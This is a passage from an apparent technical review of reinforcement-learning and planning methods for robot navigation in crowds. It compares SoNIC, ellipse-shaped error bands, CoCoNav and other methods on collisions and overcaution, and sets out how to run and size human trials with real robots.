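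At a limit of 0.8, SoNIC performs almost the same as the fixed penalty, with a collision rate of 5.4 percent and a time of 13.6 seconds, compared with 5.1 percent and 13.5 seconds. The two methods seem to trade time against collisions at about the same rate, although SoNIC intruded somewhat less. The limit has the advantage of letting a designer choose a point on this trade-off directly. Yao and colleagues tested only one penalty weight, so a heavier penalty might have matched SoNIC's low collision rate.

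### Crowds that differ from training

Yao and colleagues tested the trained policies under three kinds of distribution shift. In the first, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 metres per second, compared with a maximum of 1.5 in training. In the second, all the people followed the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, added in 2025, people moved in tight groups. The table compares SoNIC with the policy that receives the error bands as input but has no limit or penalty.

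| Crowd | Collisions, bands only | Collisions, SoNIC | SoNIC's extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.2 s |
| Some people rushing | 23.0% | 12.8% | 4.2 s |
| Social force | 2.6% | 1.0% | 5.1 s |
| Groups | 16.9% | 5.7% | 4.5 s |

SoNIC timed out in at most 0.2 percent of episodes in any of these crowds. Its extra travel time was between 4.2 and 5.1 seconds in every crowd, but the reduction in collisions varied widely. It prevented about ten collisions per 100 episodes among rushing people and eleven among groups, but fewer than two in the social force crowd.

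Counting only successful episodes can make SoNIC look slower than it is, because it completes some hard episodes that the other policy fails. In the familiar crowd, the other policy failed about 6 percent of episodes. Even if SoNIC had needed the full 50 seconds for each of them, that would explain little more than 2 seconds of the 4.2-second gap. The effect could be larger among groups, where the other policy failed much more often.

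SoNIC's caution looks most excessive in the social force crowd. Almost every method did better there than among ORCA people, but SoNIC's average time rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.2 seconds. In the 2024 tests, the policy with the fixed penalty crossed the same crowd in 13.1 seconds with a collision rate of 1.6 percent. SoNIC's collision rate was 1.0 percent, a difference too small to establish with three training runs. SoNIC therefore took about 5 seconds longer and may not have collided less, although it did intrude less (2.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent).

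The word "adaptive" applies to the error bands, which change while the robot drives. The policy's behavior comes from training, so a policy that has learned to leave the crowd early may keep doing so when there is no longer much reason to.

Among groups, results varied so much between training runs that a single run would have been misleading. CrowdNav++ succeeded in 81.8 percent of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across three runs. SoNIC averaged 94.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

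Yao and colleagues found that SoNIC succeeded about as often with a predictor that assumes everyone keeps walking at their current velocity as with a learned one. In familiar episodes, it succeeded 96.0 percent of the time with the simple predictor and 96.9 percent with the learned one. In all three unfamiliar crowds, the two success rates were within half a percentage point of each other. The error bands apparently make up for much of what the simple predictor gets wrong.

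In a further test, Yao and colleagues changed whether the people react to the robot. When SoNIC was trained among people who ignored it and tested among people who made way, it collided in 0.1 percent of episodes. With those conditions swapped, it collided in half. This strongly supports training with people who ignore the robot. However, Yao and colleagues report only success and collision rates for this test. Travel times would have shown whether the robot still made wide detours around people who were ready to let it through, where unnecessary caution would be easiest to see.

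### Ellipses instead of circles

A circular error band wastes space if the prediction errors are mostly along one axis. Someone who walks fast and varies their speed may end up far ahead of or behind the predicted position but seldom far to the side. A circle large enough to cover those errors is much too wide at the sides, so the robot avoids space it could safely use.

Li and colleagues replace the circle with an ellipse. For each person, they average the past errors in a matrix S that records how large the errors tend to be in each direction, and they rescale it so that it describes only the shape. The size of an error e is then

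√(eᵀ S⁻¹ e),

which counts an error in a common direction as smaller than an equally long one in a rare direction. The same update as before adjusts the overall scale. If most errors stay within 0.6 metres along the walking direction and 0.15 metres across it, an ellipse with those half-lengths covers 0.28 square metres. A circle with a radius of 0.6 metres covers 1.13.

The ellipses had an average area of 0.35 square metres, compared with 0.89 for the circles, yet they contained the true position more often. For one-step predictions in a crossing crowd, the ellipses contained it 81.4 percent of the time and the circles 76.7 percent. Both rates are below the 90 percent target, partly because the system caps the size of the bands. Still, the circles included a good deal of space that did not improve safety.

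Li and colleagues also changed the limit. Their multiplier depends on the average cost of the worst 5 percent of recent episodes, the CVaR described earlier, so a few disastrous episodes can raise the penalty even when the overall average is low. Their results come from 1,250 episodes per crowd. In the crossing crowd, 11 or 12 people walked across the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second. In the merging crowd, people came from both sides and formed a narrow stream. In the last crowd, three quarters of the people sped up sharply partway through.

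| Crowd | Method | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Time | Intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | SoNIC | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 17.5 s | 3.1% |
| | Ellipses | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 17.0 s | 4.3% |
| Crossing | SoNIC | 70.6% | 26.8% | 2.6% | 18.8 s | 7.6% |
| | Ellipses | 77.7% | 21.4% | 1.0% | 17.4 s | 7.9% |
| Merging | SoNIC | 77.4% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 31.7 s | 4.3% |
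| | Ellipses | 84.8% | 13.3% | 1.9% | 27.2 s | 6.1% |
| Speeding up | SoNIC | 69.8% | 30.1% | 0.2% | 17.8 s | 3.9% |
| | Ellipses | 75.4% | 24.3% | 0.2% | 17.0 s | 5.6% |

The crossing crowd gives the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a method became less conservative without becoming less safe. The robot with ellipses had fewer collisions, fewer timeouts, a shorter travel time and about the same intrusion rate. In the merging and speeding crowds, it again collided less and arrived sooner, but it intruded over 40 percent more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the designer cares about people's comfort. In the familiar crowd, the new method is hard to distinguish from SoNIC with a slightly looser limit, which would also save time but increase intrusion.

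To test how much the band's shape mattered, Li and colleagues trained a version that used circles but kept their new limit and cost function. In the crossing crowd, it still collided in 25.5 percent of episodes, so most of the improvement on SoNIC's 26.8 percent came from the ellipses. Among people who sped up, the version with circles reduced collisions from 30.1 to 25.1 percent, and the ellipses reduced them by less than one more percentage point. That fits the explanation, since ellipses should help most when the people around the robot move in the same direction. The rest of the improvement could come from the limit on the worst episodes, the new cost function or the way the multiplier changes, because the method differs from SoNIC in all three.

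### When the bands leave no way through

Error bands can also bring a robot to a halt. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows this with model predictive control, in which the robot plans a short path with an explicit model, carries out the first step and plans again, without a learned policy. One baseline, ACP-MPC, forbids any path that enters an error band. In a simulated area of 10 by 10 metres with eight people walking towards the robot, it took 102 seconds on average and none of its runs succeeded, mostly because they timed out. The CoCoNav method took 39 seconds and succeeded in nine runs out of ten.

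When the crowd's behaviour changed, the bands in ACP-MPC repeatedly grew without limit, so no permitted path remained. CoCoNav updates its bands differently, which keeps them bounded. Its planner may also choose a path that enters a band, at a penalty, but a separate check tests the whole path against the bands before the robot moves. If the path fails, the robot looks for a slower or turning manoeuvre that passes, and brakes if it finds none.

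In a comparison with eight people moving in all directions, a planner that treated the bands almost as walls took 46.8 seconds, and its closest approach to a person averaged 0.65 metres. A planner with penalties and no check took 26.8 seconds and averaged 0.52 metres. The full system, which adds the check, took 28.8 seconds and averaged 0.56 metres. The near-rigid planner kept further from people but took far longer. The check added only 2 seconds, but the apparent 4-centimetre increase in distance is smaller than the variation between runs.

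Guo and colleagues ran only ten trials per setting, so their collision rates are very imprecise. A robot with no collisions in ten trials could still have a true collision rate of 26 percent. The same nominal setting produced one collision in the main comparison and two in another. The travel times are much more informative, since a difference between 39 and 102 seconds is unlikely to be due to chance. The travel times show that ACP-MPC was extremely conservative, but they don't show that CoCoNav is as safe as ACP-MPC.

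CoCoNav also has its own source of caution, a margin around each person that grows with the size of the crowd, even if each person is as predictable as before. It combines the prediction errors for all the people into one number, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and uses the resulting margin around every person. If eight people each have an error of 0.2 metres, the combined error is 0.57 metres.

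### More people than in training

Zhang and colleagues used much denser crowds, training their policy with 11 to 16 people in a 3 by 3 metre arena and testing it with up to 21. The table shows the share of 500 episodes in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
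| Without the closeness reward | 95.8% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 79.6% |
| Without the cap on neighbours | 96.2% | 94.8% | 25.4% | 2.0% |
| Recurrent policy with the same observations | 91.2% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |

The drop from 94.8 to 25.4 percent in the third row has a purely technical cause. The policy receives a list of nearby people, sorted by distance, with a fixed number of places. In training, the places after the sixteenth were always empty. Without a cap, a seventeenth person fills one of them, and the software's input rescaling breaks down. The capped version leaves those places empty whatever the size of the crowd. It succeeded in 94.0 percent of the same episodes, so the crowded arena does not explain the drop.

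The full method also rewards the robot for keeping its distance from people, and reduces this reward when many are close so that it doesn't overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal. It made no clear difference within the training range. With 21 people, it added about 7 points, although the scores without it varied widely between seeds.

Zhang and colleagues report that their robot was nearly stationary for less than 1 percent of the time, while ORCA froze more as density rose. With 11 people, the two were about equally safe, so the learned policy was less conservative by that measure. But freezing is only one form of caution, and the comparison doesn't include travel times or intrusion rates. The robot is also designed to give less weight to closeness in dense crowds, so it may have avoided freezing partly by passing close to people.

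They report an advantage over learned rivals of more than 60 points. That holds for SARL and DS-RNN, another earlier method, but the recurrent policy that uses the same observations as theirs was only 11.6 points behind with 21 people. SARL succeeded less than half the time even with 11 people, which was within its training range. It had nearly always reached its goal in the sparser crowds of Van Der Meer and colleagues, where people reacted to the robot. SARL may have been poorly suited to the denser arena or poorly trained for it, and in either case beating it by a wide margin proves little.

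### Staying close to one person

A detour only delays a robot heading to a fixed goal, but a robot accompanying someone loses them if it detours too far. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to accompany a person among 40 people, in walled rooms with obstacles, measuring up to 20 by 20 metres.

The robot has three costs, each with its own limit and multiplier. The first measures intrusion into the error bands of people other than the one it follows, much as in SoNIC, and the second measures closeness to obstacles. The third grows with the robot's distance from the person it follows, once it is outside that person's personal space. The first two have upper limits, but the average of the third has to match a target. Its multiplier can therefore become negative, which rewards the robot for dropping back when it has been following too closely.

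Gong and colleagues report that their method has more successes and fewer collisions than optimisation-based planners and reduced versions of the method, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. A tester would judge caution in this task by comparing how often each robot lost the person it was following at similar collision rates. The distance target reveals some caution, because an overly cautious robot falls behind and its following cost rises. But the target applies only to the average. A robot that spends half its time at the edge of personal space and the other half 2 metres behind that edge meets the same target as one that always stays 1 metre behind it.

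### Which results belong side by side

Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, so it helps that several groups ran the same ones. Liu and colleagues reported a success rate of 87.0 percent for their CrowdNav++ policy. Yao and colleagues got 86.8 percent with the published policy and 86.1 percent after retraining it, and Li and colleagues got 87.6 percent. For ORCA, the three groups got 69, 67.8 and 64.5 percent, respectively. These baselines seem to have been tested fairly, at least with their original settings. But Yao and colleagues got 92.7 percent from a similar policy just by retuning it, so the original settings were a weak standard.

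Results from the other simulations shouldn't be included in the same ranking. CrowdNav++ has 0.14 people per square metre and CoCoNav's area has at most 0.12, while Zhang and colleagues tested up to 2.33. With a body radius of 0.3 metres, their 21 people would cover about two thirds of the floor, so they are probably smaller than the people in CrowdNav++. CoCoNav also counts a collision whenever the robot comes closer than a set distance, and its average times include failed runs.

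Even scores from CrowdNav++ aren't always comparable with each other. Li and Garcke used their harder, walled version of the square to test a diffusion policy, which produces a short path by gradually refining random noise. Its score can't be compared with SoNIC's 96.9 percent unless SoNIC's robot is also trained and run with the walls in place. The corridors and doorways in the benchmark of Alyassi and colleagues would be an even harder test.

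## Testing with real robots and real people

Testers can measure how much time a simulated pedestrian loses by stepping around a robot. A real person may also feel annoyed or unsafe, or may take the robot's hesitation as an invitation to go first, and simulators based on ORCA or social forces don't model these reactions. A three-second stop can seem polite at a crossing but obstructive in a doorway, so testers have to ask people who have met the robot how its behavior seemed to them.

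Francis and colleagues describe several kinds of study for testing robots around people. In a field study, the robot meets passers-by who behave naturally, but the tester cannot repeat an encounter with a second policy. Laboratory studies allow repeated encounters, but the setting and instructions change how people behave. A staged scenario is a laboratory experiment that reproduces one common kind of encounter.

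### Five staged encounters

*A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, by Pirk, Lee and colleagues at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots, defines five test scenarios. Each has a start and end point for the robot and a short instruction for the person.

| Scenario | What should happen | What the person rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontal approach | They approach each other along a straight line, and the robot gives way early | Whether the robot moved aside, blocked their path, kept a comfortable distance, nearly hit them and made its intention clear |
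| Intersection wait | Their paths cross, the person keeps walking, and the robot stops until they are out of sight | Whether it let them cross at a comfortable distance, changed course, paid attention and stopped |
| Intersection gesture | Both stop, the person waves the robot through, and it goes | Whether it kept a comfortable distance, stopped, followed the gesture and paid attention |
| Narrow doorway | Whoever reaches the door first goes through | Whether it got in the way, moved aside, made room and made its intention clear |
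| Blind corner | They meet suddenly, and the robot yields or has anticipated the meeting | Whether it moved aside, stopped, forced them to walk around it and nearly hit them |

After each run, the person rates four or five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A run takes 15 to 45 seconds, and the ratings take another 20 to 40.

Pirk and colleagues wanted a robot that people would hardly notice, so a robot scores well on most of the statements by yielding. This makes the statements better for detecting a pushy robot than an overcautious one. In the intersection wait, a robot that stopped and never moved again could get top marks on three of the four statements. A tester who suspects excess caution should add statements such as "The robot waited longer than it needed to" and time how long the robot takes to set off once the person has passed.

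The gesture scenario is the most useful for detecting excess caution, because the person has explicitly given the robot the right of way and it no longer needs to yield. But a policy that receives only people's positions and velocities can't recognise a wave, so the tester also has to check what the robot could perceive.

### What the ratings showed

Pirk and colleagues first tested a robot that planned its path with model predictive control. They ran each scenario ten times at each of two places in their building. The average ratings were mostly between 2 and 3, with scores for negative statements flipped so that higher always meant better. At the intersection, people strongly disagreed that the robot had stopped to let them pass (1.3 at one place and 1.2 at the other).

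The doorway got some of the lowest published averages, 1.9 and 1.7, but these seem to contain a mistake. They can be reproduced only if the score for "It was clear what the robot wanted to do" was also flipped, even though the statement is positive. Without that flip, the averages are about 2.6 and 2.4. People found the robot's intention very clear (4.4 and 4.3) but still agreed that it got in their way (4.1 and 3.7), so a robot can be inconsiderate even when its intention is clear.

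To check whether the ratings were reliable, Pirk and colleagues repeated the frontal approach 30 times with three participants, whose average ratings were 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8. One person then did 90 runs in three sets, with averages of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6. Pirk and colleagues conclude that batches of up to 30 runs already give meaningful results. But ratings for individual statements were much less stable. The same person's average for "The robot nearly collided with me" ranged from 1.0 to 3.0 between sets, although the policy and the place hadn't changed.

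Three people are also too few to represent the public, and Pirk and colleagues don't say how they recruited them. Recruitment matters because experience with robots affects ratings. Researchers told Francis and colleagues that newcomers to robots tolerated mistakes least, robot researchers tolerated more, and the staff who look after the robots tolerated the most. A trial with coworkers may therefore make a robot look more acceptable than it would be to strangers.

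The protocol clearly distinguished two policies. The second added a neural network, trained to imitate 300 expert runs, that suggested intermediate points along the path. Each policy did 20 runs of the frontal approach.

| Statement | Planner alone | Planner with learned waypoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot moved to avoid me | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| The robot obstructed my path | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| It kept a safe and comfortable distance | 2.0 | 4.3 |
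| The robot nearly collided with me | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| It was clear what the robot wanted to do | 2.6 | 4.3 |

The overall averages were 2.2 and 4.3, a gap far too large to be explained by variation between runs. But the expert runs all came from the frontal approach, so the second policy was trained on the same situation as the test. Neither policy came from reinforcement learning, so the comparison is better evidence for the questionnaire than for any method in the earlier sections.

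Pirk and colleagues don't report collisions for each policy, so their study also doesn't show that ratings can distinguish policies that collision counts can't. People rated the two policies very differently on near-collisions, so simply measuring distance might also have distinguished them.

The best evidence that participants' ratings add information comes from a single run at the blind corner, in which the robot drove onto the participant's foot. An outside observer would hardly have noticed, but the participant strongly agreed that the robot had nearly hit them head-on. Trepella and colleagues instead collected ratings of recorded runs. Many more people can rate the same run from a recording, but they can miss a contact that the participant would notice.

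### SoNIC on a terrace

Yao and colleagues ran their SoNIC policy on a real robot without further training, but they clipped and smoothed its commands. The robot, a ROSMASTER X3, had wheels that let it move sideways without turning. It sensed people with a lidar, which measured distances in one horizontal plane about six times per second. A laptop detected and tracked people in these scans, predicted their paths and chose the robot's velocity. The team ran the tests on an outdoor terrace of more than 15 by 20 metres.

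Yao and colleagues describe four episodes. In the first, a person walked around the robot and then stood still behind it, and the error band around the person's predicted positions shrank almost to zero in about three seconds. They write that this allows safer decisions "without being overly conservative", but the policy wasn't driving the robot in that episode, so the episode shows only that the bands adapt.

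The second episode is more informative about caution. The robot detected a person about to cross its path at 2 seconds, slowed down at 3, turned to pass behind them at 3.5 and was past at 4.5. It gave way without a long stop, which is how a robot should behave around people. In one of the other two episodes, the robot reached a fixed goal through a dense crowd. In the other, it covered more than 20 metres by following a goal that stayed 5 metres ahead of it.

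Yao and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, how many succeeded, how many ended in a collision or how another policy did on the same terrace. They systematically measured only computing time. Each main part of the software took less than 0.1 seconds even in the worst case, so slow software probably wasn't a major problem. The lidar was a tighter limit, since a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 25 centimetres between scans, which is the whole comfort margin around a person's current position in SoNIC's cost function.

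Yao and colleagues also mention occasional failures when the robot missed a person or the light disturbed the lidar. The tracker discards anyone it has detected in fewer than 90 percent of scans. This removes false detections, but it could also remove a real person partly hidden by others. The robot might then drive close to that person and look reckless, even though the policy never received their position.

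The 2025 successor apparently reports the same runs, since Yao and colleagues describe the same robot, terrace and events, at the same times. They plan larger trials that will also record how often somebody has to intervene. The hardware runs show that the policy can work on a real robot and can give way sensibly. It is not yet known whether the policy also makes the long detours among real people that it made in simulation.

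### Caution around unfamiliar people

A robot that keeps a wide distance from everyone wastes time on people who are easy to avoid. In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024) modified the SARL policy so that the robot is more careful only around people who move differently from those in training.

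They started with simulated ORCA pedestrians and added random movement. Each pedestrian has a deviation value ρ and moves with the velocity

(1 − ρ) · ORCA velocity + ρ · random velocity.

The highest possible ρ rose to 0.5 during training. A separate neural network learned to estimate ρ from a person's recent speeds and accelerations. With five seconds of history, its estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.1. The reward penalises the robot for coming closer to a person than

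0.2 + ρ metres,

so it should keep 0.2 metres from a fully predictable person and 0.7 metres from one with a ρ of 0.5.

Pohland and colleagues tested the policy in 100 simulated scenarios with up to 20 people, who moved according to three different rules. The original SARL policy collided in 26 percent of episodes and the modified one in 11 percent, with almost the same travel time. Their claim of 82 percent fewer collisions counts repeated collisions within an episode. A version that trained with erratic people but had no estimate of ρ collided in 13 percent of episodes, which is about as safe given only 100 episodes. But in the slowest tenth of trials it took 2.11 times the fastest time, compared with 1.77 for the full method. The researchers watched some of its runs and judged it overly cautious towards everyone. Selective caution therefore seems to have saved time without making the robot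 less safe.

Pohland and colleagues then compared SARL and the modified policy on a TurtleBot, a small research robot, with one forward-facing colour and depth camera. In three scenarios, people behaved much as they had in training. They crossed the robot's path, passed it, or walked in the same direction while one overtook the other. In the other two, a person stood still or stopped walking, which was unfamiliar because the ORCA pedestrians in training kept moving. The two policies behaved similarly in the familiar scenarios, but the modified policy stayed farther from people in the unfamiliar ones. The researchers don't report the distances or the number of trials. They also didn't test zigzagging or other erratic walking, because the camera's view was narrow and the image processing was slow.

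SoNIC and the modified policy of Pohland and colleagues respond to a standing person in opposite ways. SoNIC's error bands shrink because the person's position is easy to predict, while the modified policy keeps extra distance because standing still is unfamiliar. The extra distance is unnecessary if the person stays still, but it may prevent a collision if they suddenly walk off. Pohland and colleagues note that keeping more distance works less well in tight spaces. A person standing near the middle of a corridor could leave such a robot with no acceptable way past.

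### Running a trial

A trial that is meant to show whether a learned policy is too cautious could follow these steps:

1. Test every policy in simulation first and bring only the promising ones. Francis and colleagues warn that a policy with a component removed can behave in unexpected ways, and that testing poor variants wastes participants' time. Obtain informed consent and any ethics approval that the institution requires.
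2. Put one person in charge of stopping the robot, with a fixed rule for when to do so. Someone who takes a second to react will let a robot at 1 metre per second travel another metre, so early runs should be slower. Record every intervention and count it against the policy, because a trial without collisions may owe its clean record to the supervisor.
3. Have each participant walk the routes without the robot, to establish their normal speed and path.
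4. Run the staged scenarios. Each participant should meet every policy in random order without knowing which is which. Otherwise, people may rate later policies more kindly simply because they have got used to the robot.
5. Collect ratings after each run, including whether the robot waited too long. Tell participants where to walk, but not that the robot should yield, since that would influence what they expect.
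6. Log where and how long the robot stopped, and record people's positions with a sensor that isn't on the robot.
7. If the staged runs go well, let people move freely around the robot. Francis and colleagues suggest a "Robot Happy Hour", where recruits attend a social event while the robots operate. Open public spaces come last, still with a supervisor.

To measure how much people give way to the robot, the tester should record each person's largest sideways shift and any loss of speed, compared with that person's walk without the robot. Path length is a poor measure because someone who drifts 0.6 metres sideways over 3 metres and returns over the next 3 metres walks only 12 centimetres further.

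The outside sensor also helps to explain unnecessary stops. After the run, the tester can feed the sensor's more accurate positions to the policy and see whether it would still have stopped. If not, faulty perception probably caused the stop; otherwise, the policy itself is the more likely cause.

### What a small trial can show

Suppose each of 12 people tests two policies in all five scenarios, twice each. That makes 20 encounters per person and 240 in total. At the speeds that Pirk and colleagues report, each person's encounters would take 12 to 28 minutes, plus time to reset the robot.

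Such a trial can show a strong preference. If the 12 people had no real preference, the chance that at least 10 of them would rate the same policy higher overall would be about 4 percent, and the chance that at least 9 would do so would be about 15 percent. The trial can also reveal large differences in waiting time, and a single collision proves that a policy can fail in that situation.

A test with 120 encounters per policy is too small to establish that collisions are rare. Even if a policy had no collisions, the 95 percent upper bound on its collision rate would be about 2.5 percent, by the 3/n rule. The test is also too small to confirm the advantage SoNIC showed in simulation, where the limit on intrusion cut collisions from 5.9 to 2.9 percent. Detecting a difference that large with 80 percent probability would take over 700 encounters per policy.

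More people usually help more than more runs. If people's typical ratings differ with a standard deviation of 0.6, and one person's ratings vary by 1.1 between runs, then with n people and k runs each the average has a standard error of

√(0.6²/n + 1.1²/(n · k)).

Ninety runs with one person give a standard error of 0.61, while six runs with each of 15 people give 0.19. Even with 15 people, the result applies only to people like the participants and to the places in the trial. A policy that 15 students find courteous in a wide corridor may seem slow to hospital staff at a busy doorway.
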